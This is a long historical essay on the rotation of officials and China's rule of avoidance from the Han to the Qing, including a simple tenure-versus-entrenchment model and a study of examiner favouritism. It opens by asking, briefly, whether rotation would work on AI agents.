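# Rotation of officials and the Chinese rule of avoidance, and whether rotation would work on AI agents

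## Why rulers move their officials

Rotation of officials is the practice of moving office-holders from post to post, on a schedule or at the ruler's will, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Many large states have combined it with a rule of avoidance, a ban on serving where one has family or native-place ties. Imperial China kept officials out of their home provinces, Ottoman sultans constantly moved governors and judges, and Soviet leaders reshuffled the party secretaries who ran the regions. Rulers in all three feared that an official who stayed too long in one place, or who served among his own kin, would gather a following and stop obeying the central government. The same worry may apply to AI agents, meaning AI models with tools, access rights and a continuing task. If an agent accumulates something in its post that makes it hard to remove, replacing it periodically may or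 may not have the same effect as moving a governor.

A ruler needs people to collect taxes, judge lawsuits and command garrisons in places the ruler may never see, and these officials soon know more about those places than the ruler does. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on the work of another (the agent) but cannot fully watch it. The problem is serious with governors, because the centre needs capable people who can handle budgets and infrastructure and deal with local unrest, as Hazell (2025) explains in *Shuffling to co-opt*, a study of regional governors in Kazakhstan. But capable people also have better reasons to be disloyal, because they can tell which challengers are strong and can expect work under whoever wins.

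Rulers also face a danger that ordinary employers rarely do, which is that a subordinate, such as a governor or general, might take their place. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, previewing a theory of dictators and their right-hand men, says its peculiar feature is that the agent can try to become the principal through a coup.

One response is to watch officials more closely. The Seljuk vizier Nizam al-Mulk, in *Book of Government; or, Rules for Kings* (1091), held that a king should hear of it if someone five hundred farsangs away (roughly 3,000 kilometres) wrongly took a chicken. He wanted informers in every place, answerable to the king alone and paid regularly from the treasury, and spies on the roads dressed as merchants, Sufis, pedlars and beggars. Governors and army commanders had often planned rebellion, he wrote, and spies had given the king time to strike first. But informers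 are agents too, and may act in their own interests. Nizam al-Mulk wanted them to be above suspicion and without self-interest, which is a hard standard to meet. Rotation requires less intelligence about officials. A ruler can move a governor every three years without knowing whether the governor is plotting, so long as he has somewhere to send him and someone to replace him.

### Ties brought and ties formed

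Avoidance and rotation deal with ties that form at different times. An official posted to his home town already has cousins, schoolfellows, land and old family quarrels there. A ruler who applies the rule of avoidance appoints an outsider instead, but the outsider forms ties after he arrives. He dines with the merchants, learns which landowners matter, perhaps marries a daughter into one of their families, and after fifteen years he may be hard to tell from a native. Rotation interrupts this process by moving him to another post. It does little to prevent the problem with a native official, who has local ties from the start.

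Medieval Genoa combined avoidance and rotation in one office by requiring its holder to be an outsider and limiting his term, usually to one year. From 1194, after three decades of intermittent war between its leading clans, the city hired a podestà to govern as judge, administrator and military commander. The Genoese also made rules to keep him from forming local ties during his term. Neither the podestà nor his close relatives could buy property, marry, trade or socialise in the city. Because each clan dominated its own quarter, he moved his lodgings from one quarter to another until the city built him a residence. At the end of his term he stayed fifteen days while auditors reviewed his conduct, then left, having agreed not to return for several years.

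Tenure is the time a person actually spends in one post, which can be much longer or shorter than the term the rules prescribe. Tenure matters more here than the prescribed term because an official can build a following only during the years he serves. Entrenchment is the growth, over time in a post, of whatever makes removing the holder difficult or damaging. Even a loyal governor can become entrenched if he alone knows where the grain is stored, because the province would suffer if he left.

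Entrenchment helps explain why rulers move officials who have done nothing wrong. In *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi estimated how the risk of dismissal changed with time in office for cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa. The risk rose at first and then dropped once a minister was fully entrenched. Some of that drop might come from sorting, since a leader who dismisses the ministers he distrusts is left with the ones he trusts. But if even part of it reflects entrenchment, a ruler who waits for proof that a minister is dangerous may get it only after the minister has become hard to dismiss.

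### What an official builds up

An official who stays in a post can accumulate five things:

1. Local allies, such as landowners, merchants or fellow officials who will speak for him or keep quiet for him.
2. Knowledge that nobody else has: which land escapes tax, which accounts are false, who owes what to whom.
3. Subordinates he chose, who owe their places to him.
4. Control of money or troops.
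5. People who would lose by his removal, such as contractors, creditors and clients.

Together these make up a local power base, which an office-holder can use to resist the centre. His allies, who do things for him, overlap with the people who would lose by his removal, but the two groups are not the same. A contractor whose income depends on the official may never do him a favour, or even like him, yet will still fight to keep him in his post.

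Rome is the classic case of troops becoming loyal to their general rather than the state. In a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* headed *That prolonged commands brought Rome to servitude*, Niccolò Machiavelli traced the fall of the republic partly to the practice of extending generals' commands. It began when Publius Philo's year as consul ran out while he was besieging the town of Palaeopolis. He was close to victory, so the senate kept him on as proconsul, the first man to hold that position. As Roman armies went further afield, the senate kept extending commands for the same reason. No single extension was foolish, but repeated extensions kept soldiers under one general for years, and they came to look only to him and disregard the senate. Marius and Sulla were therefore able to find men who would follow them against the public good, and Caesar found an army with which to overthrow the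 republic.

An official can also become powerful without commanding soldiers, through what he learns about the place he governs. The economist Weijia Li (2019) modelled an official who stays in a jurisdiction long enough to learn how profitable an entrepreneur's project really is. He can then bargain for a much larger share of the proceeds, and an entrepreneur who foresees this may not invest at all. Information and power are interchangeable in Li's model, which is perhaps too neat, but the model includes a source of power that the Roman story leaves out.

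Governors can also cause trouble without rebelling. According to Hazell, governors who embed themselves use patronage to win local popularity and the backing of regional elites, and then ask the centre for more money, powers or independence. Rulers also worry about officials closer to home. Baturo and Olar attribute the loyalty of the Belarusian elite under Alexander Lukashenko largely to his frequent reshuffles of civilian and security officials, which kept any of them from building a strong base from which to challenge him.

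### How long to leave someone in a post

If moving officials cost nothing, a ruler could do it every week. It costs a good deal. Each change of hands brings a handover cost, meaning what is lost in vacancy, travel, relearning and unfinished work. Hazell adds that local connections, for all their dangers, help a governor to understand the place he runs. Machiavelli conceded the point for Rome: without prolonged commands, the Romans might have taken longer to build their empire. (He also saw a cost on the other side, which is easy to forget. Long commands meant that fewer men learned to command.)

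A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Let t be the number of years since an official arrived, and T the number of years he serves before the ruler moves him.

In a simple model, an official who has held a post for t years has skill worth a(1 − e^(−t/τ)) a year to the ruler. This value is zero when he arrives, climbs quickly and then levels off towards a, the value of someone who knows the job fully. The number τ sets the pace of learning, with skill reaching about 63 per cent of a after τ years and about 95 per cent after 3τ. The ruler also loses c·t a year to entrenchment, a loss that starts at zero and grows steadily without levelling off. Each handover adds a one-off loss of K.

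Now add these up over one tenure. A fully skilled official would have produced aT. Learning on the job loses aτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) of that. The cost of entrenchment rises in a straight line from zero to cT, so its total is the area of a triangle, cT²/2. Subtract K for the handover, divide everything by T, and the yearly average is

a − [aτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) + K]/T − cT/2

The part in square brackets is the price of a newcomer, relearning plus handover. Longer tenure spreads that price over more years. The last term is the average yearly cost of entrenchment, and it grows with tenure. The best tenure is the one at which another month would add exactly as much to the cost of entrenchment as it would save on newcomers. In symbols, setting the slope of the average to zero gives

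aτ[1 − (1 + T/τ)e^(−T/τ)] + K = cT²/2

With a = 10, τ = 1, c = 1 and K = 3, the condition becomes 13 − 10(1 + T)e^(−T) = T²/2. Both sides equal about 12.6 when T is 5.0 years, which is the best tenure. (Dropping the exponential term, which is small by then, gives an estimate of √26, or 5.1.) If entrenchment does twice as much harm, so that c = 2, the best tenure falls to about 3.4 years. The yearly averages for a range of tenures are as follows.

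| Tenure in years | Yearly average, c = 1 | Yearly average, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | −1.3 |

With c = 1 the curve is nearly flat around its top, so a ruler who moves people after four or six years instead of five loses very little. Moving them every year leaves him with almost nothing, because a newcomer produces skill worth about 3.7 in a single year, from which the handover subtracts 3 and entrenchment 0.5. Doubling the damage from entrenchment shortens the best tenure by only about a third, because the loss from each handover stays the same. Even with the tenure adjusted, the ruler's yearly average falls from 4.9 to 2.9, so rotation limits the damage from more threatening officials but does not undo all of it.

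Raising the other numbers has the opposite effect. Doubling K to 6, with c back at 1, lengthens the best tenure to about 5.6 years, and doubling the learning time to two years lengthens it to about 6.2. Other things being equal, postings should therefore be longer where travel is slow or the work is hard to learn.

In the model, an official behaves the same way however long he expects to stay. The emperor Tiberius thought otherwise, according to Josephus in *The Antiquities of the Jews*. Asked why he so seldom replaced provincial governors, Tiberius answered that all governors try to enrich themselves, and that one who expects a short and uncertain stay plunders faster, while one left in place eventually has enough and eases off. He told of a wounded man covered in flies who begged a passer-by not to drive them away, because these flies were already full of his blood and fresh ones would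 arrive hungry. Tiberius sent only two procurators to Judea in twenty-two years, Gratus and Pilate.

This is doubtful evidence of Tiberius's motives. Josephus says he put everything off, and in the same passage has him delay prisoners' hearings to prolong their misery, so his concern for the provincials is hard to believe. The argument could still hold without him, but only if greed has a limit. If governors stop stealing once they have enough, frequent rotation makes the province enrich one after another, but if they never stop, long tenure gives each of them more time to steal. The argument also depends on what officials expect next, since a man whose future posts depend on his current record has a reason to hold back. Li's *Rotation, Performance Rewards, and Property Rights* reaches a similar result with a formal model, finding that rotation alone worsens officials' extraction from firms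 and helps only when combined with performance evaluation.

### The reset assumption

The tenure model also implicitly assumes that entrenchment returns to zero when a new official takes over. It sets the harm from entrenchment at c·t, where t is the time since the present official arrived, so t restarts at zero with each successor.

Li's 2019 model makes a version of the same assumption, that an official's knowledge of his old jurisdiction becomes completely useless to him once he moves. This is reasonable for knowledge about a particular place, but much less safe for the rest of the list. The subordinates he chose stay in their posts after he leaves. His allies can offer the newcomer the arrangement they had with him, and the contractors who would have lost by his removal will want the newcomer to accept it. In Genoa the podestà left every year, but the clans remained and kept arming themselves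 and building up followings. The system broke down under their rivalry in the fourteenth century.

The effect of replacing an official depends partly on who succeeds him. Turnover is called disruptive when an outsider takes over, because this breaks local ties, and non-disruptive when the successor is another insider. The political scientist Samuel Morgan Martin compared newly appointed Russian governors in the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012. Regions fell by an average of 16 places in the ranking of support for the Kremlin's side if the new governor had no connection to his predecessor, but did not fall if the two were connected. The Kremlin presumably did not choose between insiders and outsiders at random, so some of the difference may reflect problems that existed before the change. Still, the network that brought in the votes seems to have survived the governor's departure when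 his successor belonged to it. The Kremlin also seems to have needed that network, which complicates the idea that a ruler should want local ties broken.

If part of the entrenchment survives each handover, rotation removes only the rest, while the ruler still bears the full loss from each newcomer's inexperience. The surviving part keeps growing from one holder to the next, and no choice of tenure length T will slow it. Very short tenures could even speed it up, because a newcomer has to learn the post from the people who stayed behind and depends on them most in his first year.

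## How the Chinese rule of avoidance grew, from the Han to the Ming

A ruler can keep officials out of their home districts only if he chooses who governs each district. The Zhou kings, who preceded the first Chinese empire, mostly could not choose, because lords inherited their territories and their families had been local for generations. In 221 BCE the ruler of Qin conquered the last rival state and divided the whole country into commanderies, each made up of counties, under officials he appointed and could dismiss. Qin fell within fifteen years, but the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE) kept its system. At first the Han emperors also let relatives and old comrades run semi-autonomous kingdoms. Seven of these kings rebelled in 154 BCE, and by the early first century CE the court ran the kingdoms much like ordinary commanderies.

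The later Han court appointed the heads of about a hundred commanderies and over 1,200 counties. *Between heaven and earth* (Brown and Xie, 2015) explains that a "law of avoidance" barred these men from serving in their home jurisdictions. The law was meant to prevent collusion with local interests and to make harsh policies easier to carry out, since even an honest official might hesitate to enforce them on people close to him. The court also limited terms to a few years and sent inspectors to look for administrators who mixed too freely with powerful local people.

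Scholarly histories date the rule to the Han. *Appointment for Local Administration in the Han Dynasty* (Yen, 1950), like Brown and Xie's work, treats native-place limits as a Han institution. Some reference works date the rule to the Sui dynasty (581–618). The online article *Rule of avoidance*, for example, credits the Sui with the ban on officials serving in their native places, along with terms of three or four years. The confusion probably arose because the Sui renewed and widened the ban after more than three centuries of near-continuous division.

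Han rules reserved some posts for outsiders and others for natives, as the full title of Yen's study indicates. Governors and magistrates came from elsewhere but recruited their staff locally. An outsider who could not follow the local dialect therefore had staff who could, and these staff also had relatives in the district.

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that short terms, avoidance and inspectors made administration less precise and did little for unity. Brown and Xie disagree with much of Weber's account, but their cases show that outsiders could still side with local people against the court. Around 155 CE a magistrate named Han Shao, posted far from home, risked execution by opening the state granaries to famine refugees over his deputy's protests. His superior shielded him, and four officials from his home area later put up a stone monument in his honour. Brown and Xie argue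 that Han officials needed a reputation for virtue to advance, and that the people they governed could supply it. Avoidance kept officials away from their relatives but did not remove this incentive.

### The three mutuals law

Even with a ban on serving at home, two officials could govern each other's home districts and trade favours by going easy on each other's relatives. According to the *History of the Later Han*, a fifth-century work by Fan Ye, the court noticed such cliques and ruled that neither men from two provinces nor families joined by marriage could supervise each other's homes. By the 170s it had added a stricter measure, the "three mutuals" law (*sanhu fa*).

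The text of the law has not survived. A Tang commentary on Fan Ye's history mentions only marriage ties and pairs of provinces. Modern historians often extend the rule to a chain of three provinces, and on that reading it worked as follows. Suppose a man from Yan province governs Ji, and a man from Ji governs Xu. A candidate from Xu then faces three bans:

1. He cannot govern Xu, because it is his home.
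2. He cannot govern Ji, because a man from Ji already governs Xu, and the two could trade favours directly.
3. He cannot govern Yan, because that would close a ring. The man from Yan would have power over families in Ji, the man from Ji over families in Xu, and the man from Xu over families in Yan, so a favour could travel all the way round.

The empire had thirteen provinces, so these two appointments alone would leave him ten. Every further appointment created more bans, and marriages added others. The same commentary records how Shi Bi obeyed the law. When he was appointed governor of Shanyang commandery, he reported that his wife's family came from a county there, and the court sent him to Pingyuan instead.

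In about 175 the scholar Cai Yong complained to the throne that the law was leaving posts empty. You and Ji, two northern provinces that supplied the army with armour and horses, had long gone without inspectors, who by then were close to being provincial governors. War and famine had already drained both provinces, yet the ministers responsible spent more than a month without choosing anyone. When Cai Yong asked why, they said they were avoiding the three mutuals. By his count the bans ruled out men from eleven of the thirteen provinces, and time restrictions could exclude even candidates from the other two.

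Cai Yong thought that clear laws and the fear of punishment would control officials well enough without the ban. He also pointed to Han Anguo and Zhu Maichen, whom earlier emperors had sent to govern their home regions for their ability. These precedents suggest that the Former Han applied avoidance with some flexibility. The court ignored his request to suspend the law. His figures may be exaggerated, since he was arguing for repeal, but the long vacancies suggest that ministers were enforcing the law even when it harmed the frontier.

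### Sui and Tang: outsiders further down

During the centuries of division after the Han, great families came to dominate local staff posts and much of the higher bureaucracy. A governor from outside could do little against subordinates from his district's leading clans. Emperor Wen, the founder of the Sui, responded by taking appointments away from local chiefs. From 583, the Ministry of Personnel in the capital chose even the assistants in prefectures and counties, and it chose them from other districts. This extended the ban on serving in one's home district to assistant posts, which the Han had often let natives fill.

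The Sui also tried to limit which relatives officials took to their posts. An order of 594 forbade officials serving outside the capital to take their parents or any son aged fifteen or over. Grown sons could do business, marry locally and sell access to their father, and relatives left at home may also have served as a guarantee of his loyalty. Prefects and magistrates moved after three years and their assistants after four. Little evidence survives of how far officials obeyed the family ban, but complaints about the workload show that the new appointment system took effect. The scholar Liu Xuan told the minister of personnel that earlier courts had sent only a few dozen appointees to each province, whereas the ministry now had to handle every post.

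The Tang dynasty (618–907) kept the native-place ban but changed where it applied. An edict of 765 barred a man from serving in his home prefecture, his home county or the counties next to it, but exempted the two capital prefectures. Tang rules also kept close relatives out of linked jobs in the same office, where one might have to check the other's work. Early in the ninth century, remonstrance officials, whose job was to criticise policy, objected when the chief minister Du You's son received a post among them. They argued that a son could not be expected to attack his father's mistakes. The court offered the son a lower post of the same kind, but the officials objected again, and he ended up in the imperial library.

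Around 708 the Tang censor Lu Huaishen complained that prefects, their senior aides and the magistrates around the capitals seldom completed the four annual evaluations that made up a full term. Many left within a year or two, and some after three to five months, whatever their record. He argued that ordinary people could not settle under such officials, and that the officials spent their time looking for their next promotion. He asked the court to stop moving anyone who had not completed four evaluations.

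On the frontier, by contrast, the court wanted experienced commanders and let them stay, much as the Roman senate did with its proconsuls. An Lushan took over one north-eastern command in 742, added a second in 744 and a third in 751, and rebelled in 755. The dynasty survived, but for much of the next century and a half military governors in the north-east chose their own successors, often their sons. The edict of 765 had little force in places where the court could not appoint the governor.

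### Song: relatives and three-year terms

The founders of the Song dynasty (960–1279) had seen generals of this kind install and depose emperors. They replaced the generals with civilian prefects, whose title meant "temporarily in charge", and gave each prefect a deputy who had to countersign his orders. The normal term was three years, but it was shorter in some distant regions.

The Song court also wrote much more detailed rules about relatives. Chinese law ranked kinship by five grades of mourning, with longer and more severe mourning owed to closer relatives. Rules from the 1040s applied avoidance to paternal relatives in all five grades, and to specified relatives through mothers and wives, when one would supervise the other or their duties were connected. The junior man was usually the one who moved. The rules were meant to stop relatives from protecting each other. An uncle auditing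 his nephew's accounts, for example, might overlook problems. For the same reason, relatives of civil-service examiners sat a separate paper.

Emperors made exceptions to the native-place ban as a mark of favour to eminent men they trusted, and the ban applied mainly to officials they did not know. Han Qi, a leading statesman of the eleventh century, governed his home prefecture of Xiangzhou more than once. He built a hall there called Daytime Brocade, a name that alludes to a successful man coming home in fine clothes for his neighbours to see.

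The reformer Wang Anshi described the harm done by frequent moves in a long memorial to the throne in 1058. He wrote that officials did not stay long enough to learn their work, and the people under them had no time to get used to their direction. Good officials left before their projects succeeded, and bad ones left before their failures came to light. He treated the labour of seeing off one official and welcoming the next as a minor problem, along with the tampering with registers that went on in between. His point about bad officials complicates the case for rotation, because quick moves make it harder for a ruler to find out which officials are bad.

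### Early Ming: from north–south exchange to the home province

The founder of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), Zhu Yuanzhang, tried a much blunter form of avoidance, sending northerners to govern the south and southerners to govern the north. Under an order of 1380, men from Shanxi, Shaanxi, Henan, Sichuan and the area around modern Beijing were to serve in Zhejiang, Jiangxi, Huguang and the region around Nanjing, and men from those southern provinces were to serve mostly in the north and the far south. The scheme broke up regional groups more thoroughly than a ban on serving in one's home district could, but it made many officials travel very far to places where they could not understand the people they judged.

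The exchange did not last. The official *History of Ming* records that, once the government had settled, officials could serve anywhere outside their home province, and school officials were exempt even from that restriction. Enforcement varied with how much the court suspected particular regions. According to *Networks rewired* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the court kept men from the most successful provinces out of important tax posts but let some men from weaker provinces govern their hometowns.

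Ming officials came up for evaluation after three, six and nine years, so a full term could be long, though many moved much sooner. Local people sometimes asked to keep an official. When Kuang Zhong, prefect of Suzhou, completed nine years in about 1440, more than 20,000 residents petitioned for him to stay. The court raised his salary grade and left him in Suzhou, where he died in office. Kuang came from Jiangxi, so he met every requirement of avoidance, but he had still built up the kind of large local following that rotation was supposed to prevent. The court seems to have taken this support as a sign of good government.

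### Did native-place ties bend official judgement?

Every version of the rule was based on the assumption that officials would favour people from their own area. Zheng and colleagues tested a form of this assumption using the records of 12,752 men who passed the highest civil-service examination between 1400 and 1580. The candidates were not related to the examiners, and most had probably never met them, so the study isolates the effect of a shared province better than most historical evidence can.

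Examiners graded the national metropolitan examination anonymously. Candidates had numbers in place of names, and 200 to 300 copyists rewrote the essays so that nobody could recognise the handwriting. But from 1427 the court enforced regional quotas, after years in which southerners had taken most of the places. In 1397 every successful candidate had been a southerner, and the furious emperor had the papers marked again and gave degrees only to northerners. To apply the quotas, examiners had to know where each paper came from, which could still lead them to favour candidates from their own native place.

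Each examination usually had two chief examiners from different provinces. Zheng and colleagues counted a candidate as tied if he shared a province with at least one of them, as about 21 per cent did. They then compared the rankings of tied and untied candidates, adjusting for age, earlier examination results, schooling, family background and the general strength of each province.

Candidates with ties ranked higher. In a model of the order in which candidates finished, the coefficient for a tie was 0.072, with a standard error of 0.025. This means that a candidate with a tie finishes ahead of an otherwise identical one without it about 51.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism. In an average class of 288, that advantage moves a candidate up roughly five places. Zheng and colleagues describe the same effect as saving a 33-year-old about nine years of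 effort. That sounds much larger because, in their model, a man had to be many years younger to gain even a few places.

Favouritism also varied widely between examiners. Those from Zhejiang, Jiangxi and Yingtian, the three provinces that supplied 59 of the 92 chief examiners, showed almost none. For examiners from other provinces, the coefficient was 0.170, or about twelve places. Zheng and colleagues suggest that men from weaker provinces had fewer allies in the bureaucracy and more to gain from each new one, and that the court watched them less closely. Favouritism was also stronger among examiners with more brothers, whose families had more at stake at home.

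Zheng and colleagues also argue that the quotas created the favouritism by turning a man's province into a political interest. The evidence for this is thin, because rankings survive from only two examinations before 1427, with a total of 212 candidates. Because the records cover only men who passed, they don't show whether examiners also failed outsiders to make room for men from home. A style shared by examiners and candidates from the same province could also explain part of the result, although candidates who had specialised in the same classic as an examiner gained no measurable advantage.

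The premise of avoidance therefore holds, at least for small favours among strangers. A magistrate serving at home would have dealt with cousins and neighbours, and would probably have felt more pressure than an examiner reading numbered papers, but the study doesn't measure how much more.

Avoidance left native-place ties in the capital intact and may have strengthened them. Officials' extended families stayed in their home districts, and the officials had to return there when they retired. From about 1410, men from the same area founded native-place associations in Beijing, usually with a building to meet in. The historian Ho Ping-ti, whom Zheng and colleagues follow, counted the rule of avoidance among the causes of their founding.

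A powerful man in the capital could also make allies of the outsiders whom avoidance sent to his home province. Zhang Juzheng, who dominated the government in the 1570s, came from Huguang, so the rule kept him from governing it. Of the 70 active members of the group that carried out his reforms, 11 were from Huguang and another 21 were outsiders who had served there and had his patronage.

### Drawing lots

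Avoidance limited where an official could serve, but the Ministry of Personnel still chose among the remaining posts. Most candidates could legally be sent to either a rich county near the capital or a poor one in the far south-west, and a candidate with a powerful friend could hope for the rich one. Sun Piyang, who became minister of personnel in 1594, had a reputation that kept most officials from asking him for favours. Palace eunuchs still asked, and he could not easily refuse them because they had influence with the emperor.

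Sun responded by having each candidate draw his own lot for a post, which left the minister no decision for a eunuch to influence. Sun's biography in the *History of Ming* credits him with the method, but another chapter traces it to a proposal of 1601, which Sun carried on when he later returned to the ministry. The lottery covered regular appointments such as county magistrates, while senior officials continued to fill the highest provincial posts by recommendation.

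Candidates praised the lottery for its fairness. It also made it harder for a man in Zhang Juzheng's position to choose who governed his home county. The scholar and official Yu Shenxing objected that men differed in ability and counties differed in difficulty, and that a ministry which ignored both was like someone who covers a mirror and expects to see a reflection. A lottery could send a timid beginner to a county full of bandits and an experienced judge to one with few lawsuits. The government nevertheless kept the lottery until the dynasty fell in 1644.

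## Qing China: strict rules, short stays and permanent clerks

The Manchus, a people from the north-east, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. They kept the Ming ban on officials serving in their home province, but a man who lived near a provincial border could still legally govern a county a day's walk from his house, where he might have friends. In 1703 the court closed this gap by barring officials from any post within 500 li (nearly 300 kilometres) of home, even in another province. An official whose family had moved had to avoid both the old home and the new one.

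As under the Song, an official could not serve under a close paternal relative or certain relatives by marriage. The rules also covered ties to examiners. By convention, a man who passed the civil-service examinations became the lifelong pupil of the examiner who had passed him, even if they had never met. If the examiner later became his superior, they were supposed to declare the connection, and the pupil might have to move to another post.

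Bannermen, the members of the Manchus' hereditary military organisation, had their own avoidance rule. The organisation included Mongols and the Chinese families who had joined the Manchus early, and many of its members had homes around Beijing. Manchus and Chinese bannermen needed special permission to govern Zhili, the province around the capital, according to *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty* (Chu and Saywell, 1984), a study of the 504 men who served as governors-general. In a 1726 edict, the emperor explained that Chinese bannermen were kept out of posts near Beijing because they had relatives and acquaintances throughout Zhili and much of their land was there.

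The rule was looser for school officials, who could work in their home province but not in their home prefecture. They supervised students and did not collect taxes or judge lawsuits, so they had less to offer a relative. Tristan Brown (2025) explains in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* that the rule applied only to officials appointed by the central government, and the magistrate was the lowest of these in a county. The diviners, physicians and heads of the Buddhist and Daoist clergy who held local office under him could be natives.

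### One magistrate's career

Suppose a man named Shen, from Shaoxing in Zhejiang, has an ordinary career. He passes the highest examination in the 1740s and waits several years to be assigned a county. When his turn comes, he draws a lot at the Ministry of Personnel, because the Qing had kept the Ming lottery for ordinary posts. He cannot serve anywhere in Zhejiang, or in Suzhou, which is in the next province but only about 150 kilometres from his home. Xuzhou, at the far end of that province, is allowed. If his uncle is a prefect in Jiangxi, Shen cannot take a county in that prefecture.

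The magistrate draws a county by lot in Guangxi, in the far south. After an audience with the emperor, he borrows money for the journey, which will take months. He also hires private secretaries who know law and taxation, which the examinations hardly covered. When he arrives, he has about two months to check his predecessor's accounts. If he accepts them and money is later found missing, he may have to replace it himself.

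Every third year the government reviewed all provincial officials except governors and governors-general in the "great reckoning". Because the review followed a fixed calendar, Shen might face it after two years in the county or after two months. His prefect would write the first assessment, which went through the governor to the ministry. A rating of "outstanding and distinctive" usually led to another imperial audience and a promotion, while a finding such as corruption or incompetence could end his career. But the governor, who had probably not been in the province long either, had few ways to check what he read about a magistrate. Chu and Saywell cite an edict of 1666 in which the emperor acknowledged that some governors took bribes in review years, at prices that varied with the official's rank.

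Suppose Shen does well, and then his father dies. He must report the death, hand over his seal and go home to Shaoxing for 27 months of mourning. Someone else takes over his county, and after the mourning Shen waits for a different one. An official with two living parents could expect to lose two posts this way. The court took the duty seriously even for the highest provincial officials. In the late seventeenth century it dismissed a governor-general for building himself a mansion when he should have been mourning his mother.

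Even if Shen's parents stay healthy, his governor may move him. A magistrate who has managed a quiet county well is an obvious choice when a post opens in a difficult county elsewhere in the province.

### How long officials stayed

Chu and Saywell calculated that governors-general, most of whom supervised two or three provinces, stayed in each post for an average of two years and nine months. For lower posts, they drew on research published in Taiwan in the 1970s, including Li Guoqi and colleagues' study of prefects and magistrates.

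| Post | Period | Tenures under one year | Tenures under three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial financial commissioner | 1796–1908 | 45.9% | 81.6% |
| Provincial judge | 1796–1908 | 40.1% | 89.6% |
| Prefect | 1644–1911 | 46.7% | 76.1% |
| District (county) magistrate | 1644–1911 | 49.0% | 78.8% |

Nearly half of all magistrates left within a year, and about four in five left before completing three. Most therefore faced no more than one great reckoning in any county they governed. In the simple model of tenure given earlier, one-year stays were worth almost nothing to the ruler.

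The short stays of governors-general, the highest provincial officials, look deliberate. Only 8.9 per cent ever returned to a post they had held, and only 15 per cent rose directly from governor to governor-general in the same area. During the Qianlong emperor's reign (1735–96), the average tenure of Han Chinese governors-general fell from four years and eleven months to three years. But over their whole careers, governors-general in that period spent more years in the office than those in other periods. Chu and Saywell conclude that the emperor had come to trust these men with high office for longer, provided that they did not spend all that time in one place.

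They also suggest that the Manchu court was particularly wary of Han Chinese, who made up most of the population. The averages for the whole dynasty only weakly support this, since Han governors-general stayed in a post for about two years and nine months and Manchus for about a month less. The court seems to have worried about anyone who governed a large area for long.

Mourning, illness, promotion and dismissal also shortened county magistrates' time in post, even though the emperor wanted them to stay longer.

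### Three years to move, five to rise

The court had worked for centuries to stop officials from settling in, but in the Qianlong reign it tried to keep them in place for three years. Under a new rule, a governor could request an official's transfer only after the official had spent three years in his current post, and his promotion only after five. Zhang (2018), in *“三年准调、五年准升”之例*, describes this rule as an attempt to stop the constant moves and the changes of policy that came with them.

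The rule conflicted with the way governors filled difficult posts. The government graded each county on whether it lay on a major route, had a heavy workload, was behind with its taxes or was hard to control. The Ministry of Personnel chose magistrates for the easier counties. For counties with three or four of these problems, the governor proposed someone, usually a magistrate who had done well in an easier county. The new rule required that magistrate to have three years in post.

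There were not enough eligible men. According to Zhang, governors asked Beijing to send candidates so often that the court soon had to amend the rule. From 1748 a governor could write to the emperor directly, in a confidential letter called a palace memorial, and explain why an important post needed a particular man before he had completed his three years. In 1752 the governor of Jiangxi still had to ask Beijing for magistrates for two difficult counties, Shangrao and Nanfeng. His senior subordinates had reported that only a few men in the province's easier counties had completed three years, and that none of them was suitable.

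*清代、督撫による地方官人事からみる王朝統治の一側面* (Yamamoto 山本, 2019), a Japanese study of how governors influenced local appointments, collects the surviving requests from twelve months of 1751 and 1752. Governors asked for 105 appointments outside the normal rules. In 28 they wanted to transfer a man who had not completed three years, and in 17 to promote one who had not completed five. Other requests involved posts that belonged to the ministry, or officials with penalties on their records. The emperor granted at least 68 of the 105, and approved 38 without consulting the ministry.

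One governor-general wanted to promote Chen Qiuyuan, the magistrate of Kunming in Yunnan, to run the border district of Tengyue. Chen had not completed five years in Kunming, but he had been in Yunnan for a long time and understood the frontier, and the emperor agreed to the promotion. Short tenure in a county could therefore hide much longer experience of the province. The governor-general was also recommending Chen for the local knowledge that rotation was supposed to limit.

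Gong Shimo was less lucky. He had spent sixteen years and eleven months as an acting magistrate in one place after another when the governor of Guizhou tried to promote him in 1752. The ministry replied that acting service did not count, and the emperor agreed. Careers like Gong's are a reason to treat the tenure figures with some care, because a list of magistrates does not distinguish a few months as a stopgap from a few months in a regular appointment.

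Historians disagree about what the governors wanted. Zhang thinks the exception of 1748 let them move people as they liked. Yamamoto thinks they mainly wanted suitable men and no vacancies, and points out that they sometimes gave up control over appointments. In 1734 the governor of Hunan asked to choose the magistrates of three counties that had proved hard to govern, but offered the ministry the choice in seven others that had become peaceful. Yamamoto's reading fits that evidence better, although a governor who cared only about good administration would still have undermined the rule. Every flood or border problem gave him a reason to move his best magistrate, so the best magistrates were the most likely to be moved out of their counties.

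### The people who stayed

A magistrate like Shen might not understand the people who came before his court. Officials everywhere used a common spoken language based on northern speech, but most villagers did not speak it, and a northerner in Guangdong or Fujian could follow almost nothing. In 1728 the Yongzheng emperor, Qianlong's father, complained that he could not understand officials from those two provinces at their audiences. He asked how such men could judge lawsuits elsewhere, and warned that underlings would have to relay what each side said and would add to it and distort it.

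These underlings were the clerks and runners, the locally recruited staff of the magistrate's office. Clerks drafted documents and kept the files and tax registers. Runners served summonses, made arrests and pressed villagers for their taxes. By law a clerk could serve only five years, but many stayed on under another name or passed the job to a relative, and some sold it. For most of the dynasty the government paid clerks nothing and runners very little. They lived on the fees they charged people for filing a lawsuit, registering a land sale or just getting a document to the magistrate's desk.

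The clerks were hard to replace because they knew how the county ran in practice. A tax register might list owners who had died or sold their land decades earlier, and only the clerk who collected from it knew who farmed each field. If a magistrate dismissed that clerk, the taxes might not come in, and the magistrate would answer for the shortfall at his next review.

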